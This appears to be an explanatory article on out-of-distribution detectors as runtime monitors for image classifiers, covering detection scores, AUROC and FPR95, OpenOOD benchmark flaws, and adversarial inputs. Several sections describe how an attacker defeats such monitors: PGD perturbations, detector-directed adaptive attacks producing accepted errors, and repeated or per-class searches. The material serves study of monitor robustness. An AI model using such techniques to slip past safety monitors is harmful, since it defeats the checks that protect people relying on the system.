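# Adversarial inputs close to the training data, and why out-of-distribution benchmarks do not measure them

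## What an out-of-distribution detector does, and what an adversary changes

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs beside a machine-learning model and scores how closely each input resembles the model's training data. When the score crosses a threshold, the detector rejects the input, and the surrounding system can discard the model's output or fall back to something safer. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and those from a different source are out-of-distribution. Detectors are needed because a neural network produces an answer for any input of the right size, so a classifier with ten animal classes will assign a photograph of a lorry to one of them.

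A self-driving car might use a classifier to identify traffic signs in its camera feed. In ordinary conditions, the car acts on the classifier's labels. A runtime monitor is any component that checks a model's inputs or outputs during use and can reject them. In this car, the monitor scores how unfamiliar each camera frame is. If a frame is too unfamiliar, the monitor hands the car to a simpler controller that ignores the classifier and stops the car.

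Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, designed a system of this kind for a simulated aircraft that taxis by camera and for a simulated delivery drone. The aircraft's network was trained on images of clear mornings, and its position estimates become unreliable in rain. When the OOD score crosses a threshold, a controller that doesn't use the network takes over. The network outputs a position instead of a class, but the score triggers the fallback in the same way. The fallback also needs a safety argument, because a drone that descends whenever its monitor fires may land in a tree or on a road. The planner therefore always keeps a safe resting state within reach.

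This protection depends on the monitor raising an alarm. In an accepted error, the classifier gives a wrong label and the monitor lets it through, so the car acts on that label and the trusted controller never takes over.

### Kinds of shift

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate covariate shift with a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. The classes are the same but their appearance has changed. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation of labels to inputs, p(y|x), does not. Hodge et al. also describe a car built for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. If the sign belongs to a class absent from the training data, the shift is semantic, and no label the classifier can give would be right.

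Research on OOD detection for image classifiers mostly addresses semantic shift alone. *COOkeD* (2025) states the usual rule that a covariate-shifted image still counts as ID, since the classifier ought to label it correctly. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blurry image of a dog, which a good system should still label as a dog. This rule would make the rainy runway images ID, although they are the ones the monitor has to catch. So "OOD" can refer to different sets of images in a safety document and in a benchmark.

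Researchers also separate near-OOD test sets, which look like the training data, from far-OOD test sets, which clearly do not. For a classifier of dog breeds, photographs of wolves would be near and scans of handwritten digits far. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) draws the line by how similar in meaning the new classes are to the known ones. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) call a test set near-OOD if it differs from the training data only in class, and far-OOD if it also differs visibly in style. Both definitions apply to whole datasets and do not measure how far a particular image lies from the training images, which an adversary can control.

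### Three scores

Three scores recur throughout the literature. All are post-hoc, meaning an engineer can add them to a trained classifier without retraining it.

A classifier with K classes turns an input x into K numbers, the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x), and its label is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the largest of these probabilities as a score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

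$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" acknowledges that individual softmax probabilities are a poor measure of confidence. To work as a detection score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) only has to be generally lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, put forward as a replacement, uses the denominator of the same fraction. With a temperature parameter T, which is 1 in the simplest case, it is

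$$S_{\text{energy}}(x)=-E(x)=T\log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}$$

MSP depends only on the differences between logits, whereas the energy score also depends on their overall level. For example, logits of 8, 2 and 1 give an MSP of 0.997 and an energy score of 8.00. Subtracting 5 from each logit leaves the MSP unchanged but lowers the energy score to 3.00. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training raises the overall level for data like the training data. Their argument is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the training loss also depends only on differences between logits and so cannot by itself determine that level.

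The Mahalanobis score works one step earlier in the network. Let h(x) be the feature vector, the list of numbers in the layer just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of the training images in each class, and a single covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, with distance measured in units of the training data's own spread:

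$$S_{\text{Mah}}(x)=\max_c\;-\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25. An image 2 units from its class mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. An image 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16, because training images hardly vary in that direction. Lee and colleagues also refine the method by taking a weighted sum of such scores over several layers and by slightly changing each input to raise its score before the final measurement.

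In all three formulas, a higher value means a more familiar input, and the detector accepts x when S(x) ≥ τ for some threshold τ. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease images, instead uses the energy with its original sign, so a higher value means a less familiar input.

Liu and colleagues set τ using only ID data, so that the detector accepts a high fraction of it, typically 95%. This is useful because the procedure needs no OOD examples, and nobody can collect every kind. But accepting 95% of ID data means rejecting the other 5%. A camera that delivers ten ordinary frames a second would therefore trigger the fallback once every two seconds on average, unless the system combines evidence over several frames.

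### AUROC and FPR95, worked by hand

Two figures usually summarise a detector's performance. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a random ID input as more familiar than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower values are better.

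Suppose a detector gives five OOD images the scores 0.95, 0.71, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.31, and gives five ID images the scores in this table.

| Score of the ID image | OOD images that score lower |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 |
| 0.97 | 5 |
| 0.93 | 4 |
| 0.88 | 4 |
| 0.62 | 3 |

There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one ID and one OOD image, and the ID image scores higher in 21 of them. The AUROC is 21/25, or 84%. For FPR95, the threshold has to accept at least 95% of five ID images, which means all five, so τ is 0.62. Two OOD images, at 0.95 and 0.71, score above that, and FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. (With 1,000 ID images the tester could let the lowest 50 fall below the threshold.)

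FPR95 depends heavily on the least familiar-looking ID images, while AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones no engineer would choose. If the lowest-scoring ID image had scored 0.90 instead of 0.62, the threshold could rise to 0.88 and FPR95 would fall from 40% to 20%, but AUROC would rise only from 84% to 88%.

Papers disagree about which class counts as "positive", so readers can misread FPR95. Yang and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, as the calculation above does. Zhang and colleagues, in the later version of the same benchmark, treat OOD inputs as positive. A false positive is then an ID image that the detector rejects, at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD images. To catch all five OOD images in the example, the detector must reject every image scoring up to 0.95, including three of the five ID images. The same ten scores then give an FPR95 of 60% instead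 of 40%. AUROC stays at 84% because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores doesn't change the result of any pairwise comparison.

### Sampled inputs and chosen inputs

Both figures are measured on images drawn at random from fixed collections. In the example, an FPR95 of 40% means that a randomly drawn OOD image has a 40% chance of getting past the detector. Someone who finds the image that scores 0.95 can submit it and get past the detector every time, even though the detector and its benchmark score stay the same.

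*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker supplies to cause a mistake, whatever the input looks like. An attacker can do this in several ways.

One attack is to alter an ID input so that the classifier mislabels it, for example by placing stickers on a stop sign until it is labeled a speed limit sign. The image still shows a known class. By the research definition it is at most a covariate shift, so a detector for new classes could accept it and still work as specified. Detecting novelty is therefore different from detecting errors, because an input can be familiar in every ordinary sense and still produce a wrong output.

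An attacker can also start from an OOD input and alter it so that the detector accepts it. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) describes both this attack and the reverse, in which the attacker alters an ID input so that the detector rejects it. In the car, the reverse attack would let the attacker force an emergency stop at any time.

An adversary may not need to alter an input at all. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched large collections of ordinary photographs and kept unmodified images on which a given model fails. The more images an attacker can choose from, the more likely this is to work. If a detector wrongly accepts 1% of OOD images, an attacker who can try 500 independent ones has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of finding at least one that passes.

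For OOD inputs, these situations correspond to different mathematical questions. A benchmark estimates the first quantity below. An attacker who alters randomly drawn images by some small change δ faces the second, and an attacker who selects from a pool X needs only the third condition to hold:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D_{\text{OOD}}}\big[S(x)\ge\tau\big],\qquad \Pr_{x\sim D_{\text{OOD}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} S(x+\delta)\ge\tau\Big],\qquad \max_{x\in X} S(x)\ge\tau$$

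The second is never smaller than the first, because δ = 0 is always allowed, and it can be close to 100% even when the first is close to zero.

Near-distribution adversarial shift covers inputs that an adversary alters or selects so that they stay close to the training data but still cause an error or a missed rejection. Karunanayake and colleagues map distribution shifts and place adversarial examples closer to in-distribution data than changes of style or domain. Their distance from the training data is therefore of little use to a detector that looks for large departures.

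### Projected gradient descent and the perturbation budget

The standard method for altering an image is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker first fixes a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to each pixel value. A common choice is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The attacker also needs an objective L, a function that grows as the attack comes closer to success. As Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set it out, the attack starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the update

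$$x_{t+1}=\operatorname{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(x_t,y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the objective. The sign function keeps only that direction, so the attack moves every value by the same small step α. The projection then clips any value that is more than ε from its original value. For example, a pixel might have an original brightness of 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

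Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose the objective were linear near the image, with a slope of 0.05 for each value on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Moving every value by 8/255 in its worst direction would then shift the objective by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8. Random noise of the same size would shift it far less, because most of the effects would cancel.

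Testers use the budget for convenience, and real attackers need not respect it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change by the budget's measure. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to keep the changed input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Resistance to changes within the budget is therefore a limited property, but its precise definition lets testers compare results.

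### What the attack aims at

The choice of L determines which component the attack tests. In a classifier-directed attack, L is the classifier's loss on the true label y. The attacker ignores the detector, which may or may not accept the altered image. In a detector-directed attack, L is based on the detector's score S(x). The attacker raises the score to get an OOD image accepted, or lowers it to get an ID image rejected. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) calls this an end-to-end attack and criticises earlier work on defences that attacked only the classifier and then reported that the detector was robust.

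An adaptive attack is one that its author designs with knowledge of the whole defence, detector included. Against the car, the attacker wants an accepted error, and so looks for an altered image x′ within the budget that meets two conditions at once:

$$\arg\max_c f_c(x')\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad S(x')\ge\tau$$

Adding the two objectives together is an obvious approach, but Tramèr and colleagues advise against extra terms unless simpler attacks fail. One alternative they recommend is to take an ordinary image of a different class and alter x until its features match that image's. This method suits the Mahalanobis score because an exact match in the feature layer would give x′ both the other image's label and its in-distribution score.

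What an attacker can do also depends on their access to the system. The US standards body NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, which assume little or no knowledge and only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs. It classifies adaptive attacks as white-box. Few real attackers have full knowledge, but testers assume it to examine the worst case.

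One altered image that meets both conditions proves that the defence can fail. But even a white-box search that finds none doesn't prove that the defence is secure, because the search may have used a poor objective or too few steps. The failure rate measured in a PGD test is therefore a lower bound on what a better attack could achieve.

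## OpenOOD: how the standard benchmark arrives at a score

Before OpenOOD, papers on OOD detection seldom reported comparable numbers. Zhang and colleagues compared the evaluation settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of ID and OOD data. Some researchers had tuned their detectors on the same images they used for testing. Others used OOD images with obvious artefacts, which made detection trivial.

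OpenOOD fixes the datasets, the procedure and the code, so that differences in score come from the detectors. The first version, from 2022, ran mostly on small images such as handwritten digits. Its OOD images for training and testing shared some categories, which turned part of the task into ordinary classification. Version 1.5 (Zhang et al., journal edition October 2024) removes the overlap, adds large photographs and covers about 40 methods. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) uses OpenOOD to compare four ways of training a classifier, all with the same network architecture.

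### One evaluation on ImageNet

The largest OpenOOD benchmark uses ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The tester starts with a classifier already trained on the collection's 1.2 million training images, usually a convolutional network called ResNet-50. OpenOOD splits ImageNet-1K's 50,000 validation images, which are not used in training, into 45,000 for the ID test set and 5,000 for tuning. ResNet-50 labels 76.18% of the ID test images correctly.

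| Role | Dataset | Images | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | ImageNet-1K validation images | 45,000 | The 1,000 known classes |
| Near-OOD | SSB-hard | 49,000 | 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K |
| Near-OOD | NINCO | 5,879 | 64 classes, with every image checked by hand |
| Far-OOD | iNaturalist | 10,000 | 110 plant species |
| Far-OOD | Textures | 5,640 in the full collection | Surfaces and patterns |
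| Far-OOD | OpenImage-O | 17,632, less 1,763 for tuning | Varied photographs |

Many detectors have a setting to tune, such as the number of neighbouring training images to compare with. The tester tries several values and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on the 5,000 ID images and the 1,763 images held out from OpenImage-O. No test images are used for tuning, but the 1,763 held-out images come from the same collection as one of the far-OOD test sets.

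The detector then scores every test image. The tester computes one AUROC for each OOD set against the same ID images, and averages the results separately for the near and far groups. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the figures for each set for MSP on Swin-T, a small transformer network. MSP has an AUROC of 71.78% on SSB-hard and 81.72% on NINCO, so its near-OOD score is 76.75%. Its AUROC is 89.86% on iNaturalist, 83.27% on Textures and 85.77% on OpenImage-O, which gives a far-OOD score of 86.30%.

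Each dataset counts equally in its group whatever its size, so one NINCO image counts as much as about eight SSB-hard images. If the tester pooled the two near sets instead, SSB-hard would dominate and the near-OOD score would drop from 76.75% to 72.84%. Some papers pool the sets, so their scores aren't directly comparable with OpenOOD's.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets for the small-image benchmarks into "near" and "far" by content. They found this too ambiguous for ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so they sorted its OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. A near-OOD set for ImageNet is therefore one on which those detectors performed poorly, and low near-OOD scores follow partly from this definition.

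### What full-spectrum detection adds

Unlike the standard benchmark, full-spectrum detection adds covariate-shifted images to the ID test set, while the OOD sets stay the same. The tester adds 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five severities. The tester also adds 30,000 images from ImageNet-R, which show 200 of the classes in other styles, such as drawings, and 10,000 newly collected photographs of the original classes from ImageNet-V2.

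Most detectors do much worse on this test. With ResNet-50, the near-OOD AUROC of MSP falls from 76.02% to 60.79%, and its far-OOD AUROC from 85.23% to 72.32%. Most other methods lose more than ten points on near-OOD data, which suggests that they often flag images of known classes as out-of-distribution because their appearance has changed. MOS, which trains the classifier with groups of related classes, loses the least, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%.

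The added images are still a fixed sample. ImageNet-C applies the same blur whichever network is being tested, while an attacker would tailor the change to one network. The OOD images are not corrupted in the same way, so the test does not measure whether a detector can recognise a new class in a blurred photograph.

The scoring rule also creates a problem for a runtime monitor, because it requires the detector to accept every image of a known class, even when the classifier mislabels it. ResNet-50 labels only 54.35% of the full-spectrum ID images correctly, so a detector that accepted them all would follow the rule perfectly and still let through a wrong label on nearly half.

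### Near-OOD and far-OOD scores

Methods developed since MSP have improved scores much more on far-OOD data than on near-OOD data. One of the best methods in Zhang and colleagues' study is ASH, which removes many of the network's internal feature values and rescales the rest before scoring. With ResNet-50, it beats MSP by 10.5 points on far-OOD data but by only 2.2 points on near-OOD data. The study's best near-OOD result, 82.16%, came from combining ASH with AugMix, a training method that mixes several distorted versions of each image.

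*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tested nine detectors built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. These detectors compare an image with the names of the known classes, and some also compare it with the names of things outside those classes. NegLabel, which takes these extra names from a large dictionary, did best on the far sets, and CLIPN-A did best on the near sets.

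The highest recent figures come from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which used EVA02-L, a transformer about 12 times the size of ResNet-50. The table averages the paper's results over the OpenOOD datasets. The paper's ID set differs slightly from OpenOOD's, and Noda and colleagues pooled the datasets in each group, so small differences between sources mean little.

| Classifier and detector | Source | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
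|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | Zhang and colleagues | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| ResNet-50, energy | Zhang and colleagues | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ResNet-50, MSP | Zhang and colleagues | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-50, ASH | Zhang and colleagues | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix, ASH | Zhang and colleagues | 82.2% | 96.1% |
| CLIP, NegLabel | Noda and colleagues | 70.4% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, CLIPN-A | Noda and colleagues | 82.5% | 93.8% |
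| EVA02-L, best detector for each dataset | Rozumnyi and colleagues | 94.7% | 97.6% |

The last row somewhat overstates how well a detector would do in practice. Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of 21 detectors separately for each test set, which an engineer can't do without knowing what inputs will arrive. EVA02-L had also trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the SSB-hard categories, so it had probably seen labelled examples of classes that the benchmark treats as new. It is unclear how much this helps. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) looked for such an effect in another network and found no particular benefit for the overlapping classes.

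The gap between near and far persists in other recent work. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), a CLIP-based detector has an AUROC of 84.16% on NINCO and 96.74% on Textures. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, the gap is narrower and progress is slow. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proposed scoring each input by the average difference between its largest logit and the others. This score averages 88.9% on the near sets and 91.5% on the far sets, less than one point above MSP on each.

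### Saturation and harder test sets

Noda and colleagues argue that the conventional benchmarks are saturated, meaning scores are too high and too close together to separate the methods. Their results support this only for the far sets, where all nine CLIP-based detectors score between 90.35% and 94.83%. The same detectors score between 60.43% and 82.51% on SSB-hard and NINCO.

A better reason that Noda and colleagues give for new test sets is that ID and OOD images from different collections can differ in style as well as class. Their ImageNet-X avoids this by taking both sides from ImageNet-1K. WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, groups the 1,000 classes under 558 parent classes. The researchers divided the classes within each parent between ID and OOD, which gave 500 classes and 25,000 test images on each side. For example, Dalmatians are ID and Great Pyrenees dogs are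 OOD.

Scores on ImageNet-X range from 67.42% to 80.95%, and the order of the methods changes. NegLabel, the best of the nine on the far sets, comes eighth. A second set, ImageNet-FS-X, adds corrupted and restyled images to both the ID and OOD sides, unlike the full-spectrum version of OpenOOD. Every method scores about 3.5 to 7.5 points lower there, but the order hardly changes.

The detectors scored lowest on real satellite images. With 31 types of building or land use as known classes and 31 others as new ones, all nine detectors scored between 51% and 57%, close to guessing. The classifiers labeled at most about 40% of these images correctly, so the low detection scores partly reflect CLIP's limited ability to distinguish them.

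Rozumnyi and colleagues found hard OOD images inside ImageNet-1K's validation set. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 images and failed to assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each of these, and a third joined when they disagreed. They judged that 655 showed an identifiable object outside the known classes. One of these shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray. Another 962 showed a known class, and 980 remained unclear.

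The 655 images had already passed a human check as members of known classes, so they are unusually easy to mistake for those classes. Even with the best of the 21 detectors, EVA02-L has an FPR95 of 65.0% on them, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. They also make up 1.3% of the validation images from which OpenOOD takes its ID test set, so the benchmark slightly penalizes detectors that correctly reject them.

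CLIP-style models do better on these images when given suitable names to compare them with. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each known class and used the answers as names for outside classes. This cut the acceptance rate of SigLIP2-g, a large model of this kind, from 71.8% to 51.3%. When they supplied the true names of the OOD objects, it fell to 6.0%. The model's features could therefore separate most of the images, but in practice nobody has a list of every object that might appear.

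### How training changes the ranking

OpenOOD usually tests detectors on one standard ResNet-50, so its ranking may depend on how that network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested this with 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on the same ImageNet images but with differences in data augmentation, training length and method. It ran 21 detectors on each version with eight OOD sets: the five from OpenOOD, two of small images of digits and clothing, and one of simple synthetic images.

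A more accurate classifier is not always a better base for a detector, contrary to a common assumption. Averaged over all detectors, AUROC rose with accuracy up to the standard network's level of about 76%, but many of the networks below that level had been adversarially trained, so they differed in more than accuracy. Above 76%, AUROC declined slightly. Heavy regularisation, such as training on blends of two images, compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, and many detectors rely on these features and logits.

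Krumpl and colleagues then divided the variation in AUROC among its causes. The kind of OOD data explained 34% of it, and the particular pairing of network and detector explained 21%, more than either did alone. Several well-known detectors, including ASH and ReAct, performed best or nearly best on the standard network. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, ranked second across the 56 networks, but in Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD results for the standard ResNet-50 it scored only 61.70%, well below MSP. The two studies use different OOD sets, so training explains only part of that difference.

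Changing the architecture can lower a detector's score even more. ASH has a far-OOD AUROC of 95.74% with ResNet-50, but *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that with Swin-T it scores 45.37% across the five OpenOOD sets, which is worse than guessing. A benchmark score therefore describes a detector together with a particular trained network. If engineers retrain the classifier in the car, they need to test its detector again.

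### Known objects in the OOD sets

A test set can distort scores if its OOD images contain known objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues call an image OOD only if no ImageNet-1K class appears anywhere in it, even in the background. They examined 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets and found many that broke this rule:

| Dataset | Images containing an ImageNet-1K class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
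| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Sometimes the categories overlap. Places has a "hayfield" category, for example, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other images the known object is incidental. One photograph of a flying fox has oranges in the background, and "orange" is an ImageNet class. A strong transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which the benchmark counted as a false acceptance. The weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the benchmark counted its rejection as a success.

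The researchers removed the contaminated images from four of the sets and retested a transformer. On Species, the share of images wrongly accepted fell by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The earlier scores had therefore made both detectors look worse than they were and understated the Mahalanobis score's lead. The researchers' replacement dataset, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), contains only images they inspected themselves.

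OpenOOD adopted NINCO but kept SSB-hard, which still supplies half of the near-OOD score. A detector that separated every truly new image perfectly and scored the contaminated 41.6% like ordinary ID images would have an AUROC on SSB-hard of 0.584 × 100% + 0.416 × 50%, or 79.2%. EVA02-L scores 92.7%. It can reach that figure only by giving unusually low familiarity scores to many images that contain a known object, which is an error under Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition. Many of these objects may be small or in the background, so rejecting the images can be reasonable. But a higher score on SSB-hard does not always mean better detection of new classes.

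### Differences in style between the ID and OOD sets

NINCO corrected the labels but still drew its images from many outside sources. A detector may flag a photograph because it comes from a different collection, not because its class is new. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove this difference between collections. They took 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, which used the same collection process as ImageNet-1K. They left out every class that contains an ImageNet-1K class or falls within one, then spent 26 hours removing look-alikes and labelling errors by hand.

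They compared nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table shows the average AUROC of four of the detectors on OpenImage-O, which comes from an outside source, and on ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% |

ASH-B, a variant of ASH, scores 5.5 points higher than MSP on OpenImage-O but slightly lower on ImageNet-OOD. None of the other detectors beats MSP by a full point on ImageNet-OOD. Much of the apparent progress in recognising new classes therefore came from sensitivity to how the images looked.

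Other experiments in the study support the same conclusion. When the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence. The ViM detector had rated the original as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but it rated the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61.6%. The researchers also ran detectors on untrained networks with random weights, for which no image can be familiar. The detectors still rated blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar, while their scores on ImageNet-OOD stayed close to chance.

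The networks in this study were all convolutional and trained only on ImageNet-1K, so the finding that newer detectors barely improve on MSP may not hold for other kinds of networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues found clear gains over MSP on NINCO with a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Rozumnyi and colleagues report an AUROC of 96.2% on ImageNet-OOD for EVA02-L with its best detector.

### Repeated tries and the searching adversary

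Averaging over a fixed random sample is a sound way to test detectors on natural shift. Someone choosing a detector for a wildlife camera wants to know how often it will reject a new species that walks past, and a modest sample can estimate this rate well. Rozumnyi and colleagues treat each image as an independent draw that the detector accepts with probability p. The estimated rate then has a standard error of at most 1/(2√n) for n images, or about two percentage points for their 655 images.

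For an adversary, the number of tries matters too, as in the earlier example with 500 images. If each of k tries has the same probability p of acceptance, independently of the others, then

$$\Pr[\text{at least one acceptance}]=1-(1-p)^k$$

A detector that accepts 10% of OOD inputs may look good on a benchmark, but 20 independent tries give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. Seven tries give a better than even chance. At the rates EVA02-L achieves with its best detectors, at least one of 20 random images would be accepted about 21% of the time if the images came from iNaturalist, 70% from OpenImage-O and 98% from NINCO.

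Independence is a strong assumption, because it requires that the result of one try give no information about the next. Submitting the same image 20 times amounts to one try, because the detector gives it the same score each time. Similar images also tend to be accepted or rejected together. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the detector accepts every image of one class and rejects every image of the other nine. Its average acceptance rate is 10%, but if all 20 images come from one randomly chosen class, the chance that at least one is accepted is also 10%, compared with 88% for 20 independent tries.

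An adversary can exploit this pattern by submitting one image from each class, finding the class that passes, and then succeeding every time with that class. Real acceptance rates can be almost as uneven. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' study, a transformer with the Mahalanobis score had the best average on NINCO, but it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, along with 91% of cat-faced spiders and 84% of doughnuts. The fur seals add only about 1.5 points to an average over 64 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every class.

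They also tested detectors on simple artificial images, such as plain black or white ones. ViM does well on natural photographs, but it accepted every plain white image when used with either a transformer or a convolutional network trained on ImageNet-21K. An attacker who knew this could use a plain white image instead of searching for a deceptive photograph.

An attacker who searches on the live system risks being noticed. With an acceptance rate of 10% and independent tries, they should expect nine rejections before the first success, and in the car each rejection would trigger the fallback. An attacker with a copy of the classifier and detector can avoid this by testing any number of images in private and submitting only one that passes. They can also alter an image until it passes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks easily compromise existing detectors, but OpenOOD's datasets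 contain no images made or chosen to defeat the detector under test.

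## A perfect novelty detector that still misses errors

A detector can score perfectly on OpenOOD and still accept inputs that the classifier mislabels, and a runtime monitor has to catch those errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a detector that separates ID from OOD inputs without mistakes and measured how many of the classifier's errors it still let through.

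### The model's scope and the in-distribution domain

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a classifier f as the set of inputs that it labels correctly. If Ω(x) is the true label of x, the scope is

$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope (OMS), and a perfect OMS monitor rejects exactly those inputs. The in-distribution domain contains every input from the same source as the training data, and a perfect OOD detector rejects everything else. Retraining the classifier on the same data can change its scope but not the in-distribution domain.

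The two sets differ in two ways. First, the classifier labels some OOD inputs correctly, such as a photograph of a cat at four times its original brightness. An OOD detector that rejects this image discards a correct label, which makes the system less available. Second, the classifier mislabels some ID inputs, such as an unaltered test photograph of a frog that it labels as a ship. An OOD detector that accepts this image works as specified but lets the wrong label through.

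When the novel inputs belong to new classes, the first region is empty, because none of the labels the classifier can assign is right. The second region remains, regardless of the kind of novelty the detector looks for.

The edge of the in-distribution domain is also hard to locate. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images. The network labelled 93.7% of the originals correctly, 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. These figures don't show where a brightened image becomes OOD, so the tester has to choose a point. Finding the scope requires no such choice, because a tester with labelled images can check whether each answer is correct.

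### The simulated detector on 27 OOD sets

Guérin and colleagues used three training datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small images in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). They paired each with nine OOD sets.

| Training data | New classes | Changed appearance | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, SVHN, LSUN | Brightness, blur, pixelation | FGSM, DeepFool, PGD |
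| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, SVHN, LSUN | Brightness, blur, pixelation | FGSM, DeepFool, PGD |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10, LSUN, TinyImageNet | Brightness, blur, pixelation | FGSM, DeepFool, PGD |

LSUN contains photographs of scenes, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. FGSM is a one-step version of PGD, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Each training dataset had two networks, a ResNet and a DenseNet, so the 27 OOD sets gave 54 scenarios.

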